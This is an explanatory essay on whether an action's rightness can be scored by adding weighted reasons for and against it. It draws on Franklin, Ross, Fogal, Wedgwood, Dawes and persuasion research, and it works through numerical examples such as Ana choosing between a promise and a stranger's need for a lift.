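# Can Morality Be Scored by Tallying Reasons For and Against an Action?

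## What is a reason for or against an action, and what would a score be?

Weighing reasons means judging an action by comparing the reasons for it with the reasons against it, as people do when they list pros and cons. Many moral philosophers think that an action is right or wrong because of how these reasons compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* finds this assumption in most moral theories, with Kant's categorical imperative and standard rule consequentialism (roughly, the view that right actions follow the rules with the best consequences) as possible exceptions. Even a theory on which only pleasure matters may require weighing Joe's pleasure against Jack's.

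A score would express the comparison between the reasons for and against an action as a number. People could use it to rank actions, check one another's working, and train computer systems to produce higher-scoring answers, as some AI developers already do with related scores. Whether the score is sound would depend on what goes into it.

In one simple case, Ana has promised to help her friend Ben move house. As she sets out, a stranger with a broken wrist asks her for a lift to hospital, and she doesn't have time to do both. Four facts bear on whether she should give the lift.

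| Fact | For or against the lift | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger gets treatment sooner | for | 60 |
| Ana promised to help Ben | against | 20 |
| Ben carries the boxes alone | against | 10 |
| The trip uses fuel | against | 5 |

The weights are invented, and whether anyone could measure them is a separate question. "Gets treatment sooner" stands for all the good that early treatment does him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses invented numbers in a closely related case, in which a promise to meet a friend at a café has 25 units of weight and saving a child from a burning building on the way there has 100.

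### Reasons and the arguments that state them

A reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. The fact that the stranger would get treatment sooner counts in favour of the lift whether or not anybody points it out. An argument is a case that somebody states for or against an action. "His wrist is broken", "he is in pain" and "a doctor should see him soon" could be three arguments for the lift, and all three may express the one reason that treatment would help him. If a bystander wrongly argues that the stranger is faking, that argument against the lift expresses no reason. Some reasons have no argument because nobody present has noticed the fact. In Ana's case each reason has exactly one argument, which keeps the example simple but is probably rare in life.

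Reasons of this kind are *pro tanto* (Latin for "to that extent"), which means they have force but other reasons can outweigh them. Ana's promise still counts after she decides to drive to the hospital, even though it is outweighed.

A reason's weight is how much it matters to whether the action is right, and its direction is whether it counts for or against the action. In *The weight of reasons*, Fogal and Risberg (2023) analyse a reason as a source of support for an action, and its weight as the amount of support it provides. They compare support to a physical force, which has a size and a direction, and weight to the size alone. So the promise, which counts against the lift, has a weight of 20 and contributes −20 to the lift's score.

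Some philosophers deny that reasons have weights in this sense. On T. M. Scanlon's account, the stranger's need outweighs the promise if the need is a sufficient reason to give the lift, the promise is not a sufficient reason to go to Ben's, and the promise would have been sufficient had the stranger not needed help. Fogal and Risberg's main objection is that this reverses the order of explanation, since the promise would have been sufficient *because* the weightier reason would have been gone. They add that Scanlon's account cannot be used to compare the reasons of two different people, such as Anna's reason to rescue a drowning child and Jens's reason to comfort a frightened one. The dispute matters for scoring because a relation of outweighing alone yields at most a ranking, whereas a calculation such as 60 − 35 requires amounts.

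The promise could be counted as a reason against the lift or as a reason for going to Ben's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Chris Tucker thinks there is no difference between these when there are only two options, much as "Joe is taller than Jack" and "Jack is shorter than Joe" describe one relation. A careless tally can still go wrong if someone scores the lift at 60 − 35 = +25, then scores helping Ben at +35 for the promise, the boxes and the fuel, without subtracting the stranger's 60. Helping Ben then comes out ahead only because those three reasons were counted twice and the stranger's 60 was counted once.

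Reasons can also be fundamental, meaning their force doesn't come from any other reason, or derivative, meaning they have force only because of another reason. The fact that the lift would spare the stranger pain is plausibly a fundamental reason. The fact that the drive would be short is a derivative one, since it counts in favour of the lift only because a shorter drive means less pain.

### Franklin's columns and Ross's duties

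The best-known early method of tallying comes from a letter Benjamin Franklin wrote in September 1772 to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who was deciding whether to take a post with Lord Shelburne. Franklin declined to say what Priestley should choose but explained how he made hard choices. He divided a sheet of paper into two columns, pro and con, and over three or four days wrote down considerations as they came to him. Then he estimated their weights. Where a pro and a con seemed equal, he struck out both, and where one pro seemed equal to two cons, he struck out all three, until he could see which side weighed more. If another day or two brought nothing new of importance, he decided accordingly. He called this "moral or prudential algebra", though he admitted that reasons can't be weighed with the precision of algebra.

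Striking out works because it removes the same amount from each side, which leaves the difference unchanged. It requires no numbers, only judgements that items on one side are about equal to items on the other. It would help Ana little, though, because no group of her cons is equal to the stranger's 60. She can strike out nothing, and she still has to judge whether one large item outweighs three small ones together.

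Franklin was advising a friend on how to decide. In *The Right and the Good*, W. D. Ross (1930) used the same kind of comparison to explain what makes an action right. In his example, which is nearly Ana's, he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but by breaking the promise he could prevent a serious accident or bring relief to its victims. Ross thinks he should break it. G. E. Moore held that this must be because breaking the promise does more good. Ross replied that he has two duties, to keep promises and to relieve distress, and that in these circumstances relieving distress is more of a duty.

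He called them *prima facie* duties. An act is a *prima facie* duty when it has a feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if it had no other morally significant features. He listed seven kinds, without claiming that the list was complete: keeping promises, repairing one's own wrongs, returning services, distributing happiness according to merit, doing good to others, improving oneself, and not injuring others. Ana's promise falls under the first kind, and the stranger's wrist and Ben's boxes fall under doing good to others.

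Later writers mostly treat these duties as *pro tanto* reasons. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, calls the older term misleading, since "prima facie" suggests something that holds only at first glance. Ross had already made the same point, apologising for the term and insisting that he meant an objective fact about the situation. He also thought that an outweighed duty still matters, so someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve distress feels compunction and has a duty to make it up to the other person somehow.

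On this view, a reason's weight is not the amount of good that the action does. Ross imagines that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while another act would produce 1,001 units for someone he has promised nothing. He denies that the one extra unit makes it his duty to break the promise; only a much greater difference would. So tallying benefits and tallying reasons can give different results, and a list of reasons for and against the lift has to include the promise itself as well as what keeping it would do for Ben.

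Ross wrote that right acts are those with "the greatest balance" of *prima facie* rightness over *prima facie* wrongness, and Berker takes a similar passage as strong evidence that Ross would simply add and subtract. But Ross also wrote that no general rules fix how stringent each duty is, and that no principle lets us conclude from an act's good and bad features that it is right on the whole. He compared this judgement to judging the beauty of a poem. The two claims are compatible if the first is about what makes an act right and the second is about how anyone could know that it is right. Still, "balance" does not have to mean a sum, so reading Ross as adding and subtracting goes somewhat beyond what he wrote.

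### Three scoring rules

The simplest rule counts arguments and ignores their weight:

raw count = (number of arguments for) − (number of arguments against)

For Ana's lift this gives 1 − 3 = −2. Another rule adds up the weights of the reasons:

weighted sum = (total weight of reasons for) − (total weight of reasons against)

This gives 60 − (20 + 10 + 5) = 60 − 35 = +25. The two scores have opposite signs. The raw count gives every argument a weight of 1, so the fuel counts as much as the broken wrist.

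Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, a critique of adding reasons, writes the weighted sum as

Σ wᵢxᵢ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each wᵢ is a number whose sign gives the direction of a reason and whose size gives its strength. Each xᵢ is +1 if the fact holds and −1 if it does not. When all four of Ana's facts hold, the formula gives 60 − 20 − 10 − 5 = +25, as before. The two formulas differ when a fact is missing. If Ana had promised nothing, the simpler formula would drop the promise and give 60 − 15 = +45. On Keeling's version, the absence of a promise counts in favour of the lift, and the total is 60 + 20 − 10 − 5 = +65. Adding up the weights therefore still requires a choice about how to treat missing facts.

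Both versions take the weights as given. A more careful rule first asks what each fact weighs in the situation at hand, and only then adds:

adjusted sum = Σ wᵢ(c) for the reasons in favour − Σ wᵢ(c) for the reasons against

Here c stands for the circumstances, and wᵢ(c) is the weight that fact i has in them, which may be zero. Suppose Ben has already released Ana from her promise. A fixed table of weights would still give the promise a weight of 20, while the adjusted sum would give it a weight of 0 and come to +45. In the original case, the stipulated weights already fit the circumstances, so the weighted sum and the adjusted sum are both +25.

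Tucker defends a precise version of the adjusted sum called Restricted Addition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Under this rule, the weights of fundamental reasons add if the reasons do not overlap and one holds fixed every circumstance that turns a fact into a reason, stops it from being one, or changes its weight. (Two reasons overlap when they share part of their weight.) The options must also be specific enough that no further detail would change whether they are permissible. Ross is closer to this rule than to a fixed table, because he thought that each duty is more or less binding depending on the circumstances. The drawback is that most of the moral judgement now goes into deciding what each fact weighs in the case at hand, before any adding, and the adding itself settles very little.

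### From a score to a verdict

A verdict is a judgement that an action is permitted, required or forbidden. Getting from a score of +25 to a verdict takes a further rule, and Keeling distinguishes two. Under a strict threshold, one ought to do the action if and only if the sum is above zero; under a weak threshold, a sum of zero is also enough. Both imply that Ana ought to give the lift. If the stranger's treatment had weighed 35 instead of 60, the sum would have been zero, and only the weak threshold would have implied that she ought to give it.

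Other rules compare the available actions. Cullity (2018), in *Weighing Reasons*, describes a "Simple Picture" in which one sums the weights for and against each action. The reasons for an action are sufficient if no other action has more support, and decisive if it has the most support. He concludes that the picture needs correcting in some respects and that in others the question is still open. Suppose Ana could also pay for a taxi that would get the stranger to hospital just as fast, and go on to Ben's. If the fare weighs 15 and nothing else counts against the taxi, it scores 60 − 15 = +45. The lift still scores +25 and passes either threshold, but it no longer has the most support.

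A score also leaves out the total weight of the reasons on each side. In Fogal and Risberg's example, someone tells you that a coin is fair, so you should be 50 per cent confident that it will land heads. After a thousand tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, you should still be 50 per cent confident, but you now have far more evidence, and one more toss should change your confidence much less. They hold that the same can be true in practical cases. A score of +25 could come from 60 against 35 or from 1,060 against 1,035, and someone who sees only the +25 cannot tell which.

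### What makes an action right, and how a person decides

Franklin's letter describes a way of making up one's mind, while a theory of right action explains what makes actions right. The two are easy to confuse, and Berker separates them with the example of Andy, who is choosing between two apartments. Andy lists the pros and cons of each, judges how much each one counts, and sees where the balance lies. This is a model of deliberation. The claim that the balance of reasons *makes* an action right goes further, and it involves three levels: ordinary facts about the available actions, facts about which of these are reasons and how much they weigh, and facts about which actions are right. Each level depends on the one before. For Ana, the broken wrist and the promise belong to the first level, the weights of 60 and 20 to the second, and the rightness of giving the lift to the third.

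Ana doesn't have to calculate any of this. She might see the wrist, open the car door and phone Ben from the road, and she has acted rightly if the balance of reasons favours the lift. She might also tally carefully and get the wrong answer. Suppose that, unknown to her, an ambulance is a minute away, so her lift would save the stranger very little time and the reason for it weighs 10. The true sum is then 10 − 35 = −25, although +25 was a sensible estimate given what she knew. Ross holds that if full knowledge would show someone that another act was their duty, then that other act was the right one, though they may not be to blame for what they did.

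The distinction also counts against defining weight by how people ought to deliberate. Mark Schroeder proposed that one reason is weightier than another when it is correct to place more weight on it in deliberation. Fogal and Risberg reply that you may have a good reason to go next door because a surprise party is waiting for you there. You cannot place any weight on that reason in deliberation without knowing about the party, and once you know, the party is no longer a surprise and you no longer have the reason.

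## What does the number of accepted arguments show?

An accepted argument is one that a person, group or formal procedure has kept after taking objections into account. Counting such arguments is easy because nobody has to assign them weights. But the raw count for Ana's lift was −2, while the weighted sum was +25.

The two rules can disagree in much simpler cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah has promised to visit her mother, but staying at home would be more restful. With one reason on each side, the raw count is 0. But if Sarah is only a little tired, the promise matters more.

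A large enough majority of arguments can make up for differences in weight. Suppose each argument expresses a separate reason, the lightest reason weighs m and the heaviest weighs M. Then n arguments for an action weigh a total of at least n × m, and k arguments against it weigh at most k × M. The side with more arguments is certain to have more weight only if n/k is greater than M/m. Ana's weights run from 5 to 60, so the majority would have to be more than 12 to 1. With a smaller majority, the side with more arguments will often still have more weight, but one needs some idea of the weights to know when it does.

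### One reason to dance, or two?

A count also needs separate things to count. In *Reasons, Reason, and Context*, Daniel Fogal describes Billy, who loves to dance, on an evening when there will be dancing at a party. Billy is better known as Ronnie, Ralph Wedgwood's name for him in *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*.

A friend could say that the dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go, or that his love of dancing is. Either sounds fine, but it would be odd to say he has two reasons. Fogal thinks counting both would treat one source of support as two. The dancing wouldn't attract someone who hated it, and a love of dancing is no reason to go to a party with no dancing. Reasons for belief work the same way. If Sally opens a door and sees smoke, she can cite the smoke as a reason to believe there is a fire, or the fact that smoke is a sign of fire, but she doesn't have two reasons.

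On Fogal's account, such facts form a cluster, which supports an action only when all its members are present. A speaker mentions one member to stand for the whole cluster, so mentioning another as a further reason wrongly suggests a second cluster. But if somebody pays Ronnie well for every dance party he attends, there is a second cluster, and it becomes acceptable to say that the dancing and his love of it are two reasons. A speaker can therefore use the same two sentences to report one source of support or two, depending on facts the speaker doesn't mention.

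Wedgwood finds three candidates for Ronnie's reason, depending on what the listener knows. If the listener knows there will be dancing, the reason is that Ronnie loves to dance. If the listener knows that he loves to dance, the reason is that there will be dancing. If the listener knows neither, the reason is the two facts together. All three reflect the same value, Ronnie's pleasure, so Wedgwood says it would be a mistake to add them up. A raw tally of all three would count his pleasure three times.

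A rule about what qualifies as a reason might rescue the count, and Fogal considers two. The first treats one fact as the reason and the other as a background condition, but then someone has to say which is which, and many people find that dispute shallow. The second accepts only the two facts together as the reason. This makes most ordinary statements about reasons false, because the dancing alone would be only part of a reason, and so not a reason.

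Ronnie's case shows that the number of true statements beginning "one reason is" can be larger than the number of sources of support. It doesn't prove that there is never a fact about how many reasons someone has, since he has exactly one reason under both rules. But the number of sources also depends on how they are divided. Ronnie's pleasure in the first and second hours of dancing could count as two sources, or the whole evening could count as one. The choice changes the count without making the party any better for him.

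### More reasons and more reason

The word "reason" can be a count noun, like "lamp", or a mass noun, like "water". "Julie has many reasons to lie" uses the count noun and is about how many reasons she has. "Julie has lots of reason to lie" uses the mass noun and is about how much reason she has. Fogal argues that the mass sense is the basic one. Just as lights are things that give off light, he says, reasons are things that give rise to reason. A room with three candles has more lights than a room with one floodlight, but less light. In the same way, Ana has more reasons to refuse the lift than to give it, but more reason to give it.

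Fogal and Risberg call this quantity support. They take the slogan that you ought to do what you have most reason to do and rephrase it to say that you ought to do what there is most support for. The slogan is about the amount of support, not the number of sources. Fogal also leaves open the possibility that some of an action's support comes from no particular fact, in which case even a perfect list of reasons would miss it.

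In *"Reason" En Masse*, Eliot Watkins (2025) reverses Fogal's order of explanation, arguing that reasons make up reason as parts make up a whole, much as particular brushstrokes and colours make up the detail in the *Mona Lisa*. Watkins still concludes that "you can't count" reasons, although this view seems more favourable to counting than Fogal's. To explain comparisons of how much reason people have, Watkins has to give up the idea that reasons are facts.

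### How arguments come to be accepted

Arguments are easier to count than reasons, because people state them one at a time. But an argument's acceptance shows only that it survived the objections people happened to raise. People at the roadside may accept the bystander's false claim that the stranger is faking if none of them looks at his wrist.

Standards for accepting something as a reason also vary with the occasion. Fogal and Sylvan, in *Contextualism about Epistemic Reasons*, imagine that Lena saw John's coat and hat outside his office. People in a tavern might accept this as a reason to think he was at work, while a detective checking whether he was at a crime scene might not. Fogal and Sylvan leave open whether calling it a reason is false in the detective's setting or merely misleading. In either case, the people in the tavern will end up with a longer list of accepted reasons.

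The length of the search matters as well. Suppose there are ten sound and equally weighty arguments on each side of a question, and that an hour's search has a 0.3 chance of finding each one not yet found. After t hours, the expected number found is

10 × (1 − 0.7ᵗ)

which is 3 after one hour and about 6.6 after three. If people spend three hours looking for arguments in favour and one hour looking for arguments against, the expected raw count is about +3.6, although the two sides are exactly balanced. With thirty hours and ten, the gap falls to about 0.3, because both searches have found nearly everything. So long searches on both sides help, provided that the supply of arguments is limited. If new wordings count as new arguments, it isn't.

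Uneven criticism has a similar effect. Suppose each side has ten unsound arguments, and critics refute nine of those against the action but only five of those for it. The raw count is then 5 − 1 = +4, even though none of the remaining arguments is sound.

Acceptance can also depend on who is speaking. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the quality of a message's arguments, the expertise of its source and how much the issue mattered to its audience. People's attitudes depended mainly on the quality of the arguments when the issue mattered a lot to them, and mainly on the source's expertise when it mattered little. An argument may therefore get onto the list because an expert presented it to people with little at stake.

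The number of arguments can also affect how people receive them. In 1984, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students read a message in favour of a new graduation exam that would start in either one year or ten. The message contained three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak, and students then rated the proposal. *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), a Japanese summary of the experiment, reports that when the exam was ten years away, the number of arguments affected students' attitudes but their quality didn't. When it was a year away, quality affected attitudes but number alone didn't. These more involved students found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three, but nine weak ones less persuasive than three.

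In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) suggest that if strong messages are usually longer, people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength and rely on length when they aren't reading carefully. A long list can therefore persuade people who have hardly examined anything on it.

Even the "strong" arguments in this research were not necessarily sound. *A Normative and Empirical Approach to Petty and Cacioppo's 'Strong' and 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo called a message strong if readers told to think about it had mostly favourable thoughts. The experiment compares the number of arguments with how favourably readers respond to them, and does not test whether the arguments are good.

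Other evidence on the number of arguments is mixed. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) compared two arguments with six. The six changed opinions more among readers who expected to discuss the topic later, but the number made no difference to less involved readers, roughly the opposite of the 1984 result for that group. A 1987 follow-up, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, again compared three arguments with nine, using arguments of moderate quality. It raised involvement by letting students vote on their own exam questions, and found no significant main effect of number or involvement.

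The large replications have tested a related claim about argument quality, that people who enjoy thinking are more sensitive to how strong an argument is. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, describes one with 2,365 participants. They found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but those who enjoy thinking were not reliably more sensitive to the difference. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports a later attempt at nine sites, with 1,219 participants and a revised design. In that study, people who enjoy thinking were more sensitive to argument strength, though the effect was much smaller than before. The finding that people prefer strong arguments is therefore better supported than any finding about how the number of arguments affects persuasion.

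### When the count is good evidence

A count can still be useful if one treats each accepted argument as a sign that the action is right. Suppose Ana begins with no idea whether the lift is right, so that the odds are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, an accepted argument changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(argument accepted | right) ÷ P(argument accepted | not right)

If an argument is twice as likely to turn up and survive objections when the lift is right as when it is wrong, it doubles the odds that the lift is right. Three independent arguments of this kind multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which takes even odds to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 per cent. The arguments are independent if, for someone who already knew whether the lift was right, hearing one would not make the others any more or less likely.

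Three statements of the same argument raise the odds much less than three independent arguments. Once people have accepted "his wrist is broken", they will also accept "he has fractured his wrist", whether or not the lift is right, so the second statement multiplies the odds by 1, and so does a third. Together the three multiply the odds by 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. Three arguments that partly overlap usually multiply the odds by between 2 and 8, and correcting for the overlap requires an estimate of how much they share.

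If every argument for the action doubles the odds, every argument against it halves them, and all are independent, the odds change by a factor of

2^(number for − number against)

The exponent is the raw count, so in this special case the count captures all the evidence the arguments provide. When some arguments are better evidence than others, we have to add the logarithms of their factors instead, which gives a weighted sum.

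The strength of this evidence also depends on how people searched for arguments. Suppose an advocate finds three acceptable arguments for a client 90 per cent of the time when the client is right and 80 per cent of the time when the client is wrong. Finding them multiplies the odds that the client is right by only 90/80 = 1.125, while failing to find them multiplies those odds by 10/20 = 0.5. The advocate's failure would therefore be much stronger evidence than the advocate's success.

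Even high odds measure only confidence that an action is right, not the weight of the reasons for it. Ana may be almost certain that she should return a borrowed pen, even though her reason for returning it carries little weight.

### Equal weights in prediction

Psychologists have found that people can often ignore differences in weight and still predict well. The best-known evidence is in Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. A linear model multiplies each of several measures by a weight and adds the results. Dawes calls a model "proper" if its weights are chosen to best fit the outcome, and "improper" if they are chosen another way, such as by making them all equal.

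One of his studies predicted how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 psychology graduate students. The model used three measures: a test score, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's college had been. Dawes compared methods by the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's own ratings managed 0.19, although that comparison covered only 23 students. Equal weights reached 0.48. This study and four others gave these correlations:

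| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | no figure |

Equal weights predicted better than the average judge in every comparison, and better than the best-fitting weights in three of the four comparisons that used new cases. Weights fitted to a small sample also fit its random variation, and Dawes says they need 15 or 20 observations per measure before they predict better than equal weights.

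He also describes a measure very close to a raw count. One partner in each of 42 couples recorded how often the couple made love and how often they argued. Of the 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love.

These models do well partly because moderate changes in the weights barely affect the ranking. If X and Y are two uncorrelated measures on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. But before anything is added, people have chosen relevant measures, decided whether a higher value on each should raise or lower the total, and put them all on a common scale. The same few measures then apply to every case, whereas a raw count of arguments includes whatever people happen to bring up.

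The larger difference is that Dawes could check his predictions against grades, diagnoses and ratings, whereas nobody has a comparable record of which actions were right. Dawes also recommends equal weights for some outcomes that nobody can measure, such as a student's eventual professional fulfilment, as long as we know which measures indicate them. That approach could extend to morality only if each consideration counted in the same direction whatever else was true.

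The weights also matter more when the measures conflict. If r is the correlation between X and Y, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is

(4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r)

This equals 0.80 when r is 0, but falls to 0 when r is −0.8. So if actions that are good for one person are usually bad for another, two reasonable sets of weights can produce unrelated rankings.

Dawes's closest example to a moral choice has this problem. In the 1970s, Denver was arguing over which bullets its police should use. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what mattered to them and had ballistics experts rate the bullets for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure, and the city adopted it. But Dawes notes that for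 all but eight of the bullets, some other bullet was better on stopping power or harm and at least as good on the other, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight. Among the eight, more stopping power meant more harm, so the choice depended on the weights. The two kinds of risk were also almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights in effect gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power. That may be the right balance, since injuring a suspect and injuring a bystander are different harms, but no correlation in Dawes's paper could show that it is.

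## Can reasons be weighed on one scale and added?

If reasons can't all be given equal weight, someone has to estimate how much each one weighs and then combine the weights. Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?* uses a simple example to support adding them. A cinema and a restaurant are across a bridge with a $25 toll. The toll is a reason not to cross, with a weight of 25. The film is a reason to cross, with a weight of 20, and the restaurant is another, with a weight of 15. Neither is worth the toll alone, but together they weigh 20 + 15 = 35, so you ought to cross.

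The same thing happens with belief. Suppose a friend remembers reading in a textbook that a certain bird has black feathers, while you remember a documentary and a travel guide in which they were white. The textbook may be better evidence than either of your sources but worse than the two together. The same would be true in Ana's case if the stranger's treatment weighed 30, which is more than any one of her three reasons against the lift but less than their combined weight of 35.

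Nair calls combining reasons in this way "accrual". On the simplest principle of accrual, a reason of strength m and another of strength n together support an action to strength m + n. He thinks the principle fails as it stands, because some reasons give less support together than either does alone. A similar case is the version of the toll bridge in which the film and the restaurant booking are at the same time. You can't enjoy both, so the total in favour of crossing is no more than 20. Tucker (2022) explains in *A Holist Balance Scale* that the reasons to cross derive from the reasons to see the film and to eat the meal, which now compete with each other.

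Even the original case shows only that reasons combine, not that their weights add. A rule that takes the heavier reason and adds half of the lighter one gives 20 + 7.5 = 27.5, which also exceeds the toll. The two rules disagree about a $30 toll, which is worth paying if we add the full weights (20 + 15 = 35) but not if we count only half of the lighter one. We can't choose between the rules without knowing what the numbers mean.

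### Which kind of scale does addition need?

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale also lets us compare differences, but its zero is arbitrary. The gap between 10°C and 30°C, for example, is twice the gap between 10°C and 20°C, and this is still true when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, also has a true zero, so one length can be twice another.

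Each kind of scale permits some changes to the numbers, because the changed numbers carry the same information. Here is what those changes do to the toll bridge:

| Change | Toll | Film | Restaurant | Film + restaurant | Worth crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 20 | 15 | 35 | yes |
| Keep only the order (ordinal) | 25 | 10 | 5 | 15 | no |
| Subtract 15 from each (interval) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | no |
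| Triple each (ratio) | 75 | 60 | 45 | 105 | yes |

Adding up separate reasons requires measuring them all in the same unit on a ratio scale, where zero means no support at all. If the weights were only ordinal or interval, the verdict would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

A ratio scale alone doesn't show that reasons can be added. Temperature in kelvins has a true zero, but mixing two amounts of water at 300 K doesn't produce water at 600 K. Lengths add because two rods laid end to end reach as far as one rod of their combined length. To show that reasons add, one would need a way of combining them that corresponds to laying rods end to end.

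Nair recommends measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent a quantity, as the best way to justify numerical strengths. He also points out that giving every reason a number makes all reasons comparable, and that a fixed number doesn't let a reason's strength change with circumstances. He suggests possible repairs for both problems, such as giving a reason a set of numbers or a default strength.

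Ordinary language gives limited help with this question. People say that one thing is "twice as good" as another, but *Value and Scale* (2021), a study of the word "good", does not infer from this that goodness has a ratio scale. It concludes that the word has an interval scale in some uses and treats the word's application to individuals separately.

Reasons for belief are easier to measure than reasons for action, because they change how likely something is. In *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons*, Leitgeb proposes axioms on which the strengths of non-overlapping reasons add, and their total determines the ratio of the new odds to the old. Strength could then be the logarithm of that ratio, since independent arguments multiply the odds and their logarithms add. Reasons for action have no obvious counterpart to the odds. A promise makes an action more worth doing, but to say how much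 more, we would already need a measure of the promise's strength as a reason.

### Are reasons like objects on a balance?

Talk of weighing reasons suggests a balance, with reasons for an action in one pan and reasons against it in the other. In *Reflections on the Ideology of Reasons*, Hawthorne and Magidor (2018) doubt that reasons behave like this. Adding an object to a pan always makes it heavier, but adding a reason need not increase the total support. If you like red things, the fact that a scarf is red may be a reason to buy it, and so may the fact that it is bright red, but together these facts don't give you twice as much reason to buy it.

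Tucker replies that physical weight doesn't add in that way either. A phone and its processor together weigh only as much as the phone, because the phone's weight already includes the processor's. A phone also weighs less in space than on Earth. So physical weights add only when the objects share no parts and the circumstances stay fixed, and Restricted Addition sets similar conditions for reasons.

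Hawthorne and Magidor also tentatively suggest that force might be a better metaphor than weight. Tucker answers in *The Weight of Reasons* that an object's weight on a balance is the downward force it exerts on its pan, so the two metaphors lead to the same model.

These replies remove some objections to the comparison, but they don't show that reasons add. Anyone with a balance can check that two one-kilogram bags weigh as much as a two-kilogram bag, but there is no comparable test for reasons. Tucker regards addition as the hardest part of the comparison to defend. He says he wouldn't be surprised if someone found a fatal counterexample, and he keeps a fallback version of his theory that doesn't use addition.

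### Wedgwood's theorem

Wedgwood tries to derive addition from premises that don't mention it. He supports each premise without claiming to defend it fully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his derivation as an argument for something like Restricted Addition.

He begins with values, by which he means ways for an action to be good, such as fidelity, fairness or self-interest. He assumes that every reason for an action is a fact that makes the action good in one of these ways. If he promised his mother to put up the Christmas decorations, the promise is a reason to do so because putting them up would be an act of fidelity. Consequentialists can accept this assumption, and so can people who think that keeping a promise is good in itself. Even someone who thinks that all reasons come from desires can accept it, since serving a desired end is a way for an action to be good.

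The next step is the philosopher John Broome's idea that goodness reduces to betterness. To call an action good is to say it is better than some standard, usually the other available actions. Wedgwood adds that we may need to know how much better it is. A reason for the lift is then a fact that makes the lift better in some way than the alternatives.

This removes an awkward choice from the tally. Suppose A is more generous than B, and B is more generous than C. B's generosity is then a reason for B compared with C, but a reason against B compared with A. Someone listing the reasons for and against B in two columns has to put it in one of them, whereas Wedgwood just adds up how the options compare on each value. He also counts the overall amount of reason for an option as a value, since it ranks options, lets us call one of them the best thing to do, and guides our choices.

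The third step concerns measurement. Each value must have an interval scale, and the scale must also apply to uncertain prospects, by averaging. If going left would have a fidelity of 10 and going right a fidelity of 4, then letting a fair coin decide has a fidelity of

½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7

Wedgwood argues that we already apply "good" to uncertain prospects. For example, before either of them knows the verdict, a defence lawyer might tell a client it is good that the jury reached it so quickly. If our comparisons of prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, there is a scale on which the value of a prospect is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. One axiom is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. All the values have to use the same probabilities, for instance those of the person deciding.

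Two principles then connect the separate values to the overall amount of reason. Both take their name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto:

- **Pareto Indifference:** if every value favours A and B equally strongly, there is equally much reason for each.
- **Pareto Preference:** if every value favours A at least as strongly as B, and at least one favours A more strongly, there is more reason for A.

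If two restaurants serve equally good food, one is cheaper, and nothing else matters, there is more reason to go to the cheaper one.

From these premises it follows that the overall amount of reason is a weighted sum. Wedgwood states it in terms of reasons against each option:

reason against A = α₁m₁(A) + α₂m₂(A) + … + αₙmₙ(A)

Here mᵢ(A) is how far A falls short of the best option on value i, and αᵢ is the positive weight given to that value. The option with the smallest total is the one you ought to choose. Using shortfalls also solves the problem of the arbitrary zero, because a shortfall of zero means that no other option does better on that value. Similarly, although zero degrees Celsius is arbitrary, a difference of zero degrees means that two temperatures are equal.

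Wedgwood's own example is a choice between two Italian restaurants. Luna Caprese has slightly better food, and Sole Siciliano is much cheaper. He gives no numbers, but suppose Luna scores 8 for food and 3 for economy, while Sole scores 7 and 9. If a point of food quality matters three times as much as a point of economy, the totals are:

| | Shortfall in food | Shortfall in economy | Total reason against |
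|---|---|---|---|
| Luna Caprese | 0 | 6 | 3 × 0 + 1 × 6 = 6 |
| Sole Siciliano | 1 | 0 | 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 |

There is less reason against Sole, so you ought to go there. The choice of units doesn't matter as long as we adjust the weights to match. If we scored economy out of 100 instead of 10, Luna's shortfall would be 60, the weight would fall to 0.1, and the total would still be 6.

In Ana's case, the method gives a total of 35 against the lift and 60 against going to Ben's, so the lift is still ahead by 25. Because each consideration counts against only one option, nobody can count it twice by scoring the options separately.

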